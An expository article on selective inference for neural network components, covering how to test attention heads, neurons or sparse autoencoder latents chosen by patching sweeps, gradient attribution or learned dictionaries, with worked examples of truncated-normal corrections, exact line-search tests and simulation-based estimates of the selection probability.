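# Simulation-based selective inference for neural network components chosen by procedures that cannot be written down

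## Testing a component that the same data picked out

Selective inference is the branch of statistics for testing hypotheses chosen after looking at the data. An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst chose the hypothesis beforehand. Analysts often scan many candidates instead, then test the most striking one on the same data. Because a candidate can stand out by luck alone, this produces significant results too often. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) trace concerns about this practice, known as double dipping, back to the 1940s in *Inference conditional on selection*. The correction they review compares the result only with results from datasets that would have led to the same choice.

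Researchers can easily test a component on the same data that picked it out when they do interpretability research, which tries to explain what a neural network does by the workings of its parts. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls for multiple-testing methods for this situation, in which a researcher screens thousands of neurons. The classical corrections need a formula for when the search would return the same component. Searches inside networks use gradients, interventions and sometimes the training of a second network, and many of them have no known formula of this kind. Several newer methods instead rerun the search many times on simulated data to estimate when it would return the same component. Statisticians developed these methods on problems such as regression and clinical trials. Nobody seems to have published an application to network components,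 so claims about how well the methods would work there rest on reasoning.

### Components and their measured effects

A component is a part of a network that someone makes a claim about. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a component may be an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, or a neuron, a single unit in one of the layers between the heads. It may also be a latent of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first network's activations (the numbers it computes on an input) as sums of a few features from a long learned list. Each feature is called a latent, and the list is called the dictionary.

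Researchers use activation patching to find out whether a component matters. They run the model on one prompt, replace the component's activation with its value from another prompt, let the rest of the computation proceed and record the change in output, called the patching effect. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, study sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They measure the output by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the repeated one.

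Patching takes one run of the model per component. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects with only two forward passes and one backward pass, as *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) explains. Each component's attribution score is a first-order approximation to its patching effect, and the approximation can fail. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that it misses attention heads whose attention has saturated.

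Patching effects differ from prompt to prompt, so researchers average them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped the circuit behind the Mary-and-John task in the small language model GPT-2, averaged across more than 200 pairs of prompts, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) across 300 prompts. These averages are estimates, so another few hundred prompts would give somewhat different values and perhaps a different component with the largest effect.

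Dahiya and Blondin ran a search of this kind. In the fully trained model, they replaced each attention head's output in turn with an average output and selected the head whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. They tested 144 heads in the smallest of their three main models and 384 in their widest search. In the smallest model, replacing the selected head lowered the logit difference by 2.66, from 3.79 in the intact model. A head with such a large effect would probably be selected on any sample of prompts, in which case selection does little harm. Selection becomes a problem when the candidates' effects are small relative to the noise. For another claim in the same paper, about a set of heads that copy the repeated name, they chose the heads on one group of prompts and measured their joint effect on others. This avoids the problem entirely but requires extra data.

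### What the ordinary test gets wrong

Suppose that 50 heads have no effect and that their estimated effects are independent. A researcher picks the head with the largest estimate and applies the naive test, a one-sided test at the 5% level that treats the head as if she had named it in advance. The test fails to reject only if all 50 estimates stay below the 5% cutoff, which happens with probability 0.95^50. The chance of a false discovery is therefore 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

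Neufeld and colleagues found the same failure in confidence intervals using simulations. They picked the largest of several noisy measurements and drew the usual 90% interval around it. With no true signal anywhere, the interval contained the selected candidate's true mean in 0.85% of 2,000 simulated datasets. Coverage was 78% with a medium signal and 89% with a strong one, close to the nominal 90%.

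The selector is the whole search procedure, run as a program that takes data and returns the chosen component or set of components. The selection event is the set of all datasets on which the selector would return the same result as it did on the observed data. If the selector also draws random numbers, the event consists of pairs of datasets and random seeds. The target is the unknown population quantity under test, such as a head's mean patching effect over all prompts of a certain kind. Each of the 50 heads has its own fixed target, but the choice of which target to test is random. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2013) makes the same point about regression coefficients.

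The selective Type I error is the probability that the test rejects a true null hypothesis, given that the selector chose that hypothesis:

P(reject H₀ | the selector chose H₀), computed with H₀ true.

*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) proposes keeping the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, given that it was selected for testing, at or below α. In the paper's words, "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In its example, scientists each measure one quantity with standard normal noise and test it only if the measurement exceeds 1 in absolute value. The usual two-sided test, with a cutoff of 1.96, rejects 5% of all true nulls but about 16% of those tested, because nulls with small measurements are never tested. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 brings the rate among tested nulls back to 5%. In effect, this removes the evidence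 that came only from a measurement being large enough to test.

A test that is valid given each possible selection is also valid on average. Suppose the selector returns one head, and for every head with no effect the test falsely rejects with probability at most α when that head is chosen. The overall chance of a false rejection is a sum over these heads:

Σₖ P(head k chosen) × P(reject | head k chosen) ≤ α × Σₖ P(head k chosen) ≤ α.

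The last step holds because the probabilities of being chosen add up to at most 1.

Intervals can have acceptable coverage on average without having it for each candidate that might be selected. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one candidate with a true mean of 4 and others with a true mean of 0, all measured with noise of standard deviation 1. The uncorrected 90% intervals covered the selected candidate's mean 85% of the time overall, which looks tolerable. They covered it 94% of the time when the selector found the right candidate and never when it found a wrong one, because a candidate with mean 0 is selected only when its measurement is unusually high. A researcher who relied on the average coverage after selecting the wrong head would be wrong about both the head and its effect. Neufeld and colleagues therefore insist on conditional validity, though they grant that others disagree and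 that requiring it can leave a test with almost no power to detect real effects. The conditional guarantee suits a claim about one named head, because readers will want to know how far to trust that particular claim.

### The density after selection

To build a test with this guarantee one needs the distribution of the estimate given the selection. Let θ̂ be the estimate, normal with mean θ (the target) and variance σ², and write φ(x; θ, σ²) for its ordinary density. Let π(x) be the probability that the selector returns the observed result when θ̂ equals x. By Bayes' rule the density of θ̂ given selection is

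f(x) = φ(x; θ, σ²) · π(x) / ∫ φ(t; θ, σ²) · π(t) dt.

The density f is the ordinary density times the selection probability, divided by a constant that makes the total area 1. The constant is the overall chance of selection when the target is θ, so it changes with θ. *Inference after black box selection* (Markovic, Taylor and Taylor, 2019) bases its p-values and intervals on the same product. For a one-sided test of θ = 0, the p-value is the area under f beyond the observed estimate, with θ set to 0.

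If the selector keeps an estimate whenever it exceeds a threshold τ, then π is 0 below τ and 1 above, and f is a normal density cut off below τ. If the selector first adds normal noise with standard deviation η, π instead rises gradually from 0 to 1, with π(x) = Φ((x − τ)/η), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Panigrahi and Taylor (2019), in *Approximate selective inference via maximum likelihood*, work out this second case and use the added noise, called external randomization because it does not come from the data, to get shorter intervals.

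In a sweep over many heads, selection depends on the rivals as well as on the winner. Liu, Markovic-Voronov and Taylor (2023), in *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping*, therefore let π depend on a summary statistic Z, a vector of numbers through which alone the data influence the selector. (They also call it the basis.) They assume that θ̂ and Z are jointly normal and split Z into a part that moves with θ̂ and a remainder:

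Z = Γθ̂ + U, with Γ = Cov(Z, θ̂) / Var(θ̂).

The remainder U is uncorrelated with θ̂ and hence, under joint normality, independent of it. Holding U at its observed value u gives the working formula

f(x) = φ(x; θ, σ²) · π(Γx + u) / ∫ φ(t; θ, σ²) · π(Γt + u) dt.

The unknown true effects of the other heads influence the data only through U, so fixing U removes them from the test. Fixing U conditions on more than the selection, but a test that is valid for each value of U is also valid given the selection alone. This follows from averaging over the values of U, as the sum above averages over heads. The extra conditioning may reduce power somewhat.

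### A patching sweep as a drop-the-losers trial

Liu and colleagues explain their method with a clinical design called drop-the-losers, in which a first stage tests several treatments and only the best goes on to a second. A patching sweep has the same structure, with heads as the treatments and prompts as the patients. Suppose a researcher patches each of 50 heads on 400 prompts, and each head's effect varies across prompts with variance 1. The best head has a mean effect of 0.115 and the runner-up 0.095. She then patches the best head on 100 further prompts and finds a mean of only 0.03. She wants to know whether that head has a positive effect.

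The selected component's first-stage mean is almost exactly what we would expect from noise alone. Each first-stage mean has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05, and the largest of 50 independent means with that much noise and no true effect averages about 0.112.

Pooling all 500 prompts gives

θ̂ = (400 × 0.115 + 100 × 0.03) / 500 = 0.098,

with standard error σ = 1/√500 ≈ 0.0447. The naive test divides one by the other, gets 2.19 and returns a one-sided p-value of 0.014. Most readers would accept that as a finding.

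The corrected test needs π. The summary statistic is the list of 50 first-stage means. The winner's first-stage mean equals the pooled estimate plus a remainder, 0.115 = 0.098 + 0.017. The covariance of the first-stage mean with the pooled mean is (400/500) × (1/400) = 1/500, the same as the variance of the pooled mean, so Γ is 1 for the winner and the remainder of 0.017 is independent of θ̂. For the other heads Γ is 0, if the heads are independent. Now hold the remainder and the rivals' means fixed and let the pooled estimate take some other value x. The winner's first-stage mean would then be x + 0.017, and the head would still have won if

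x + 0.017 ≥ 0.095, that is, x ≥ 0.078.

π is 0 below 0.078 and 1 at or above it, so the pooled estimate follows a normal distribution truncated at 0.078. The truncation point is 1.744 standard errors above zero, and the estimate, 0.098, is 2.191 standard errors above zero. With no true effect, the pooled estimate would exceed 0.078 with probability 0.0406 and 0.098 with probability 0.0142 before truncation. The corrected p-value is the ratio, 0.0142 / 0.0406 ≈ 0.35.

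The researcher could also test the winner on the 100 fresh prompts alone, which is a form of data splitting. Their mean of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.1, which gives a p-value of 0.38.

| Test of "no positive effect" | Data in the test statistic | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | all 500 prompts, selection ignored | 0.014 |
| Truncated normal | all 500 prompts, given that the head won | 0.35 |
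| Fresh prompts only | the 100 second-stage prompts | 0.38 |

Nearly all the apparent evidence came from the fact that the head won. To win, it needed a pooled mean of at least 0.078, and it exceeded that threshold by less than half a standard error. If both of the winner's means were 0.1 higher, the threshold would stay at 0.078 but the estimate would rise to 0.198. The naive p-value would then be about 0.000005 and the corrected one about 0.0001, so the correction would not change the conclusion.

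When the selected component wins narrowly, a hard cut leaves many values of the true effect compatible with the data, so the confidence interval becomes very wide, and its expected length is infinite. Liu and colleagues also give a version that averages over the winner's first-stage mean instead of holding the remainder fixed, which makes the cut less abrupt.

The example assumes that the estimated effects are independent, as they would be in a clinical trial where each treatment has its own patients. A patching sweep usually runs every head on the same prompts, so the estimated effects are likely to correlate. The formula accounts for this through Γ, and the correlation can change the result considerably. If every pair of heads had a correlation of 0.5, the same means would give a truncation point of 0.058 and a corrected p-value of about 0.15.

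### What it means to write a selection event down

The corrected p-value took only a few lines of arithmetic because the selection event is simple. The chosen head wins when each of 49 differences, rival minus winner, is at most zero. The lasso is the classical example of a much less transparent procedure whose selection event has the same form. It is a regression method that fits a response vector y to many predictors while penalizing the sum of the absolute coefficients, with a penalty weight λ. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the predictors that remain are the selection. Lee and colleagues start from the conditions that any lasso solution must satisfy. The lasso returns a given set of predictors with given coefficient signs if and only if the coefficients, solved for under those signs, have the assumed signs and every omitted predictor is too weakly correlated with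 what the fit leaves unexplained to enter. Both requirements are linear in y, so together they form a list of inequalities Ay ≤ b, where the predictors, λ, the set and the signs determine the matrix A and the vector b.

The rest of the calculation follows the patching example. Lee and colleagues let the estimated coefficient vary and hold the independent remainder of y fixed. Each inequality then becomes an upper or lower limit on the coefficient, and the tightest limits are the ends of a truncated normal distribution. Conditioning on the set alone, without the signs, gives a union of up to 2^m such regions for m selected predictors. This makes better use of the data but soon requires too much computation as m grows. In a diabetes dataset, the lasso kept four predictors. One of them, a blood measurement labelled S3, was significant by the ordinary interval but not by the corrected one.

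Writing down a selection event means listing conditions on the data that hold exactly when the selector returns the observed result. With this list, π can be computed at any point without rerunning the selector. Neufeld and colleagues cite results for clustering, regression trees and changepoint detection, among others, but describe deriving the conditions as slow work that starts over with each new selection procedure. There have been early attempts to automate it.

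## Which selection steps in interpretability can be written down and which cannot

Researchers usually find components by patching them one at a time, computing gradients, or training a sparse autoencoder and searching its latents. These methods are all selectors, but they differ in their inputs and in what would change if someone repeated the study.

| Pipeline | What goes in | What is random | What comes out |
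|---|---|---|---|
| Patching sweep | Pairs of prompts | Which prompts the researcher happened to draw | One head, or a set of heads or connections |
| Gradient attribution | A set of prompts, or a single input | The draw of prompts, or noise within the single input | The highest-scoring components, or a region of the input |
| Sparse autoencoder search | The model's activations on a body of text, then test prompts | The text, the test prompts and the training seed | A dictionary and a latent chosen from it |

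The model under study stays fixed in all three. Running it twice on the same prompt gives the same numbers, apart from rounding, so a patching sweep has no randomness once the prompts are set.

### Patching sweeps

The sweep over 50 heads had a selection event of only 49 inequalities, even though a language model is a very complicated function. Before selection begins, the model is run on each prompt to produce 50 numbers, one effect per head. The selector averages each head's effects across prompts and keeps the head with the largest mean, so the inequalities involve only these means and not the model's internals.

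Several variants are about as simple. If the researcher keeps the top 5 heads, each of the 5 must have a larger mean than each of the other 45, which gives 225 inequalities. If she keeps every head whose mean exceeds a cutoff fixed beforehand, there is one inequality per head. If she ranks the heads by the absolute value of their means, the top head's mean must lie either above all the other absolute values or below their negatives, so the selection event consists of two separate ranges.

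A selection step becomes hard to write down when, on other data, it would have required measurements that nobody took. Suppose the researcher tunes the cutoff on the same prompts, lowering it until the retained heads, patched together, account for 80% of the logit difference. Because heads interact, she cannot calculate the joint effect of a set from the effects of its members, so she has to run the model again for each set. On other prompts, the heads would be in a different order and lead to different sets, and she would have to patch those too to find out where the tuning would have stopped. Tuning is easier to write down when the criterion is plain arithmetic on numbers already recorded, because the conditions then still form a finite list.

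Greedy pruning has the same problem in a worse form. The researcher looks for a circuit by removing edges, the connections between components. In each round she removes the edge whose removal lowers the logit difference least, then measures all the remaining edges again in the smaller network. Suppose she removes 10 of 100 edges this way. The order of removal gives 99 + 98 + … + 90 = 945 inequalities, all linear in the means she measured. But the same 10 edges could have been removed in any of 10! ≈ 3.6 million orders. Checking those orders would require measurements in 1,023 versions of the network (the full one and every partly pruned one), and she measured only 10.

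She could test the circuit conditional on both the 10 removed edges and the order of removal. This test is valid for the same reason that fixing the remainder U was valid earlier, but it loses power because it conditions on more than the selection, which statisticians call over-conditioning.

Filtering latents by attribution before patching also leaves the record of the selection incomplete. Suppose a researcher scores 100,000 latents by gradient, patches the 1,000 with the highest scores and reports the one with the largest effect. She can list the conditions under which the same 1,000 latents pass the filter and the same one has the largest effect. But that latent could also have been selected from a different 1,000, and she has no patching effects for the latents that the filter removed. Patching all 100,000 would supply the missing effects, but she used the filter to avoid that computation.

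When a person or a language model judges the results, the selection step cannot be written as a set of inequalities. For example, researchers often read the texts on which a latent is most active and keep the latent only if they see a common theme, and some have a language model do the reading. A language model can repeat its judgement on thousands of altered datasets, which is enough to estimate the selection probability π. A person would give up after a few dozen, and their memory of the earlier datasets could affect their later judgements.

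### Gradient attribution and the exact test for salient regions

The selection event can be simple even when attribution scores come from gradients. If a researcher averages these scores over many prompts and keeps the component with the highest mean, the event is the same list of inequalities as in a patching sweep, with scores in place of effects. The event is much harder to describe when the data are a single noisy input and the selector returns part of that input, such as the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. The noise then passes through the whole network before the selection, so the event depends on everything the network computes.

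Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, found an exact solution for a wide class of image networks. They model an image as X = s + ε, where s is the unknown true image and ε is normal noise of known variance, independent across pixels. A trained network gives each pixel a score, and the pixels that score at or above a threshold τ form the salient region. The null hypothesis is that this region has the same average true brightness as the same region of a reference image, such as a scan of a healthy brain. In their experiments, the scores come from class activation mapping, which weights the network's internal feature maps by their contribution to a class and needs no gradients. They expect the method to work with other kinds of saliency map.

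The test statistic z is the difference in average brightness between the two regions. As in the patching example, the method holds fixed everything in the data that is independent of the statistic. Only z can then vary, so the possible images lie on a line,

X(z) = a + bz,

where a is the fixed remainder and b gives the change in each pixel per unit of z. To calculate the p-value, one needs the set of all z at which the network would have highlighted the same region.

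Nobody can run the network at every point of a line. Miwa and colleagues avoid the need to by requiring a piecewise linear network, one that applies a fixed linear formula within each region of its input space. Convolutions are linear, and ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is linear on either side of zero. Every number in such a network is therefore a straight-line function of the position z along the line until some unit switches on or off.

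The search, called parametric programming, starts at a value of z so low that almost no probability lies below it. Each layer computes its outputs as functions of z, along with the interval on which these functions hold, and passes both to the next layer. The algorithm then finds the next point at which a unit switches or a pixel's score crosses τ. The salient region cannot change before that point. The algorithm keeps the interval if its region matches the observed one, and continues to the next interval in either case. The kept intervals form the truncation set, and the p-value comes from a normal distribution restricted to that set.

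A network with a single pixel is enough to follow the calculation. Let the pixel's score be

ReLU(z − 1) − 2 · ReLU(z − 3),

and let the threshold be 1. The score is 0 up to z = 1, rises as z − 1 until z = 3, and falls as 5 − z after that, so the network selects the pixel when z lies between 2 and 4. Suppose z is standard normal under the null hypothesis and its observed value is 3.2. The naive two-sided p-value is 0.0014. Given that z lies between 2 and 4, the probability of a value of at least 3.2 is 0.029, which is the correct selective p-value.

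A method that needs less compute would run the network once, at the observed z, and keep only the interval on which the same units stay switched on. Here that interval runs from 3 to 4, and the p-value becomes 0.50. The method is valid but over-conditioned. The pixel stays selected on both sides of z = 3, but a unit switches there, and conditioning on that unit's state removes nearly all the evidence.

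Miwa and colleagues checked the error rate on 1,000 pure-noise images at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels. At a nominal 5% level, the full search, the over-conditioned test and a Bonferroni correction all controlled the false positive rate, while the naive test did not. When they added a real signal to 256-pixel images, the full search detected it most often. The Bonferroni correction detected it least often because it corrects for all 2²⁵⁶ possible regions. In one brain scan without a tumour, the naive p-value was 0.00 to two decimals and the selective p-value was 0.43. In a scan with a tumour, the selective p-value was about 0.0002.

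They report no running times. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) describes tests of this kind as computationally demanding because they search the data space exhaustively. In *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025), Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues extended the test to networks that take graphs as input and found that the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of linear pieces the search has to visit. This was not a problem for their network, which had three layers of 10 units each.

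In *si4onnx*, Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) presented a package that reads a saved network and computes the intervals without further programming. They note that the number of linear regions grows exponentially with a network's depth and width, but they expect the running time to grow somewhat more slowly because the search covers only the regions that the line crosses within a bounded range of z. Nobody appears to have run such a search on a network close to the size of a language model.

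Exact intervals cannot be found for transformers of any size, because their attention weights come from exponentials and the network is therefore not piecewise linear. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) instead evaluates the network on a grid of points along the line, choosing each step from a bound on how fast the attention scores can change. For example, if every score is at least 0.3 away from the threshold and no score can change by more than 2 per unit of z, the selected region must stay the same for the next 0.15 units. The paper proves that the error in the p-value shrinks as the smallest permitted step and the probability outside the searched range decrease. The result is an approximation with controlled error, provided that one can find a usable bound on the rate of change. The same approach should work for gradient scores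 in a transformer, but a safe bound would probably be harder to obtain.

*Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) covers attention-based models for pathology slides. There, too, a test that searched the whole truncation set had more power than the over-conditioned test.

### Noise in one input and the choice of prompts

The tests for salient regions treat the pixels or sensor readings of one input as random, and their hypotheses are about that input. A small p-value in Miwa and colleagues' test is evidence that the highlighted region really differs in brightness from the reference image. It does not show that the network relies on the region, let alone that it would rely on a similar region in another image.

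A claim about a component usually covers a class of prompts, and the uncertainty comes from having seen only some of them. On any single prompt, the patching effect is a fixed number with no error. Suppose a head has an effect of 2 on half of all prompts and no effect on the rest, so its true mean effect is 1. A researcher who repeatedly added a little noise to one prompt from the first half would find an effect of about 2 every time and learn nothing about the other half.

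Normal noise is also a strange assumption for text. Unlike a scan, a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens that the model receives without measurement error. A researcher could add noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, but she would have to make up the variance, and the p-value would depend on her choice.

The argument for testing on the same data is also weaker for prompts. Nishino and colleagues and Katsuoka and colleagues both point out that a single input cannot be split into one part for selection and another for testing. A researcher with 400 prompts, however, can select on some and test on the rest, with some loss of statistical power.

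Prompt sampling simplifies the problem in one respect, because the selector in a patching sweep works on means over prompts. The network doesn't have to be piecewise linear, and a transformer is no harder to handle than a small image classifier. A method for components should therefore start from the recorded effects. The exact tests for neural networks are useful mainly for their line search, which also works for any selector whose decisions can be followed step by step.

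### Deriving the conditions automatically

Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*, apply the line search to ordinary program code with their software, AutoSI. The user writes the selector in a dialect of NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, and AutoSI derives the selection event. It assumes that the data are normal with a known covariance matrix and, as before, follows them along the line a + bz. It replaces each number in the program with a ratio of two polynomials in z. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing such ratios gives another such ratio, so the program can run as usual.

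AutoSI records a condition on z only when the program makes a decision. If the program finds that g is larger than h, AutoSI records that g(z) − h(z) must stay positive. The sign of a ratio can change only at a root of its numerator or denominator, so AutoSI calculates these roots and ends the current interval at the nearest one on each side. Picking the largest of m numbers or sorting them adds m − 1 such conditions. AutoSI then restarts the program just beyond the interval and continues along the line, keeping every interval on which the output matches the observed one. The final test conditions on the output alone, whatever path the program took to reach it.

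This widens the range of selectors that have an exact test, because earlier exact methods required inequalities that were linear or quadratic in the data. Katsuoka and colleagues handle a lasso whose penalty weight is chosen by cross-validation, which compares how well each candidate weight predicts held-out parts of the same data. They measure fit by R², which for each part is one minus a ratio of two quadratics in z. With three parts, comparing two candidate weights leads to a polynomial inequality of degree 12. A threshold tuned on the test data can therefore have a usable selection event, as long as every step of the tuning is arithmetic on recorded numbers.

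In simulations with 20 candidate predictors and 1,000 null p-values per setting, the method kept the error rate at 5%. Further experiments applied the cross-validated lasso to 100 random subsamples of each of seven real datasets. On data about aerofoil noise, the full search rejected the null hypothesis in 84% of subsamples, while the over-conditioned version, which keeps only the interval around the observed data, rejected it in 4%. These rates are not strictly measures of power, because nobody knows which associations in real data are genuine. Still, the gap suggests how much power a test can lose by conditioning on every step of a long calculation, and a test that conditions on the whole path of a greedy pruning run would probably lose a great deal.

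AutoSI accepts a program only if it is deterministic, uses only the four arithmetic operations (which include matrix products and inverses), bases every decision on comparisons of the results, and always stops. A patching sweep that starts from a table of recorded effects meets these requirements, and its inequalities have degree 1. Ranking heads by t-statistic (the mean divided by its standard error) would require a square root, which is not a ratio of polynomials, but the researcher can get the same ranking by comparing squared t-statistics and keeping track of the signs.

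Selection procedures that use exponentials or logarithms fall outside the class because these functions are not ratios of polynomials. This rules out any program that runs a transformer partway through, as greedy pruning does, since attention uses exponentials and the usual normalization layers divide by a standard deviation, which involves a square root. Removing these operations would not help much. Attention without the exponential still multiplies three linear functions of its input, so the degree would triple at every layer and reach 3¹² = 531,441 after 12 layers. A random step is admissible only if its outcome is fixed in advance, as Katsuoka and colleagues fix the random division of the data for cross-validation. A step that depends on a human judge is not admissible.

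### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, the selection event may be trivial or practically impossible to write down, depending on which data the dictionary was trained on. Suppose someone publishes a dictionary of 16,384 latents trained on a large body of web text, and a researcher later draws 400 prompts of her own. For her purposes, the dictionary is a fixed function, just like the language model. She measures the mean effect of every latent on her prompts and reports the largest, so the selection event consists of 16,383 inequalities of the familiar kind. If she searches four published dictionaries of this size and reports the best latent overall, the event consists of 65,535 inequalities of the same kind.

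The closest published method for learned features requires the same separation. In *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) use an encoder, a network that compresses each data point, such as a single cell's gene-expression profile, into a few numbers. They group the cells by these numbers and test whether a given gene's expression differs between two groups. The method searches along a line through the data, combining the encoder's switching points with the clustering algorithm's decisions. The encoder must be trained on independent data or otherwise fixed beforehand. Training it on the data under test would make the training part of the selection event, a case that Mizui and colleagues state their theory does not cover.

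The algebra of AutoSI helps show why training is hard to include. The smallest possible autoencoder has one latent and no activation function, and it reconstructs an activation vector x as d(e · x) from an encoder vector e and a decoder vector d. The gradient of its squared error contains products of three weights and two data values. If the weights are polynomials of degree g in z, one step of gradient descent turns them into polynomials of degree 3g + 2. From starting weights that do not depend on the data, the degree is 2 after one step, 8 after two and 59,048 after ten. Real training takes many thousands of steps and typically uses the Adam optimizer, which divides by a square root at every step and so falls outside the class of admissible programs.

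Selection also depends on the seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. A researcher can fix the seed and make training deterministic, but this does not make the selection event easier to describe. If she lets the seed vary, the same data can lead to different latents, and π becomes a probability between 0 and 1, which also has no formula. She would also have to decide what counts as the same result, because latents often do not recur from one training run to the next.

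If the web text used to train the dictionary included the test prompts, the dictionary is not strictly independent of them, though a few hundred prompts among billions of words probably had very little influence on it. Training a dictionary on a few thousand sentences from a single task and then testing it on those same sentences is a much greater concern. To find π in that case, the researcher would have to rerun the whole pipeline, including training, on altered data and count how often it returned the same latent.

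## Learning the selection probability from repeated runs

A single count of this kind is not enough for a test, because the p-value is the area under φ · π beyond the observed estimate divided by the whole area under φ · π. The researcher therefore needs π at every value that the estimate could plausibly have taken. She could pick 100 values, build an altered dataset for each and run the selector 100 times on each dataset, but that takes 10,000 runs. Spreading the runs over many values and fitting a smooth function to the results usually needs fewer runs, because the fit also uses runs at nearby values to estimate π at each value.

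### Moving the data along a line

Markovic and colleagues use the decomposition Z = Γθ̂ + U from the working formula. Γ is the amount of θ̂ that one must subtract from the summary statistic Z to leave a remainder uncorrelated with θ̂. For any constant vector c,

Cov(Z − cθ̂, θ̂) = Cov(Z, θ̂) − c · Var(θ̂).

This is zero only when c = Cov(Z, θ̂) / Var(θ̂), which is Γ. Each entry of Γ is how much one number in Z moves when θ̂ rises by 1. In the patching sweep, the entry is 1 for the winner, and for each rival it is the correlation between that head's effects and the winner's. If this correlation is 0.5, raising the pooled estimate by 0.01 raises the winner's first-stage mean by 0.01 and each rival's by 0.005.

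With U held at its observed value u, the points Γx + u form a straight line through the observed summary statistic. Markovic and colleagues draw values of x at random, move the summary statistic to the corresponding points on this line, run the selector at each point, and record 1 if it returns the observed result and 0 otherwise. They draw each x from a normal distribution centred on the observed estimate, with a standard deviation chosen at random from 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 standard errors, so some points fall near the estimate and others far from it.

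They then fit π to the zeros and ones by regression. The fitted curve s(x) is a natural spline, which consists of smoothly joined cubic pieces with a straight line beyond each end. Since π must stay between 0 and 1, they pass the spline through a link function. The probit link sets π(x) = Φ(s(x)), and the logit link sets π(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(x))).

If the selector is deterministic, the record along the line consists of unbroken stretches of zeros and ones. The running example has one switch, at x = 0.078. A researcher who knew there was only one could find it by repeated halving, and nine runs would locate it to within 0.001 in a range of eight standard errors. For selectors that take a lot of computation, Markovic and colleagues similarly suggest choosing new points where the current estimate of π is close to one half.

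They first tried the method on a problem where π has a known formula. A dataset of 100 normal measurements passes the selection if at least half of 20 random subsamples have a mean above a threshold. Because the subsamples are random, π rises gradually, from 0.05 when each subsample has a 30% chance of exceeding the threshold to 0.59 at 50% and 0.98 at 70%. They simulated 1,000 datasets that had passed, each with a true mean of 0, and ran the selector 10,000 times on each. The 95% intervals covered the true mean 95.3% of the time with the exact formula for π, 94.9% with the probit fit and 83.2% with the logit fit. The naive intervals covered it 80.6% of the time.

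The logit fit removed hardly any of the error, probably because of how the probit and logit curves differ at low values of x, where the selector almost never selects the component. When the spline continues as a straight line, the probit link makes π fall off like the tail of a normal distribution, which is roughly how the true π behaves in this example. The logit link makes π fall off much more slowly. If the fitted π is too high at low values of x, selection seems more likely than it was, and the correction is too weak.

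Estimating the chance that one subsample exceeds the threshold, then computing π from it with the binomial distribution, improved the logit fit to 93.2%. This shortcut works for any selector that repeats an independent random step and counts the successes. It also reduces the computation per run, because each run performs the step only once.

The main experiment by Markovic and colleagues used stability selection, which runs the lasso on many random halves of the data over a range of penalty weights and keeps the predictors that the lasso selects often enough. No usable formula for the selection event is known. The simulated data had 200 observations and 100 predictors, 20 of them with real effects. The selector used 5 subsamples and kept a predictor if it appeared in at least 60% of them at some penalty weight. They ran this selector 1,000 times for each selected predictor, or 5,000 full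 lasso paths per test. The 90% intervals covered the true coefficients 89% of the time with the probit link and 90% with the logit link, against 64% for the naive intervals. The logit link therefore did not hurt coverage here, though the experiment included only 50 simulated datasets.

They also tested the lasso with repeated cross-validation. The selector chose the penalty weight three times on different subsamples and kept predictors that recurred across the three results. The data had 200 observations and 50 predictors, 10 of which had real effects. They made only 100 runs per predictor, using the binomial shortcut. They report a plot rather than coverage rates.

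The method requires a selector that can run on a summary statistic that no real dataset produced. A plain patching sweep can, because it only compares means. Stability selection cannot do so directly, because it draws subsamples of observations and an altered statistic has no observations behind it. Markovic and colleagues instead added normal noise with the variance that subsampling would have caused. No such substitute exists for greedy pruning or for training a sparse autoencoder, because these selectors have to run the model on actual prompts.

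### Bootstrapping the dataset instead

Liu and colleagues give the selector a real dataset on every run. They create each one with the bootstrap, drawing observations with replacement from the original dataset. In the patching example, with 400 first-stage prompts and 100 further prompts for the winner, their method would work as follows.

1. Draw 400 first-stage and 100 second-stage prompts with replacement, keeping all the effects measured on one prompt together so that the correlations between heads survive.
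2. Run the selector on the new first-stage prompts, and record the label 1 if the same head wins and 0 if another does.
3. Record the summary statistic, which is the list of 50 first-stage means, and the pooled estimate for the head under test.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and estimate σ² and Γ from the recorded numbers.
5. Train a classifier to predict the label from the summary statistic.
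6. Evaluate the classifier at Γx + u for a grid of values x, and multiply each result by the normal density φ(x; θ, σ²).
7. Divide by the total, and read off the p-value for θ = 0.

To get a confidence interval, the researcher repeats the last two steps for many candidate values of θ. A 90% interval contains every θ for which the area below the observed estimate lies between 0.05 and 0.95. She does not have to rerun the selector, because π does not depend on θ.

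The classifier has to output the probability of selection. Liu and colleagues train it with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurred. The expected loss is smallest when the output equals the true probability of selection. Their experiments use a neural network with three hidden layers of 200 units each, trained on 3,000 datasets. The training data include the original dataset so that at least one label is positive.

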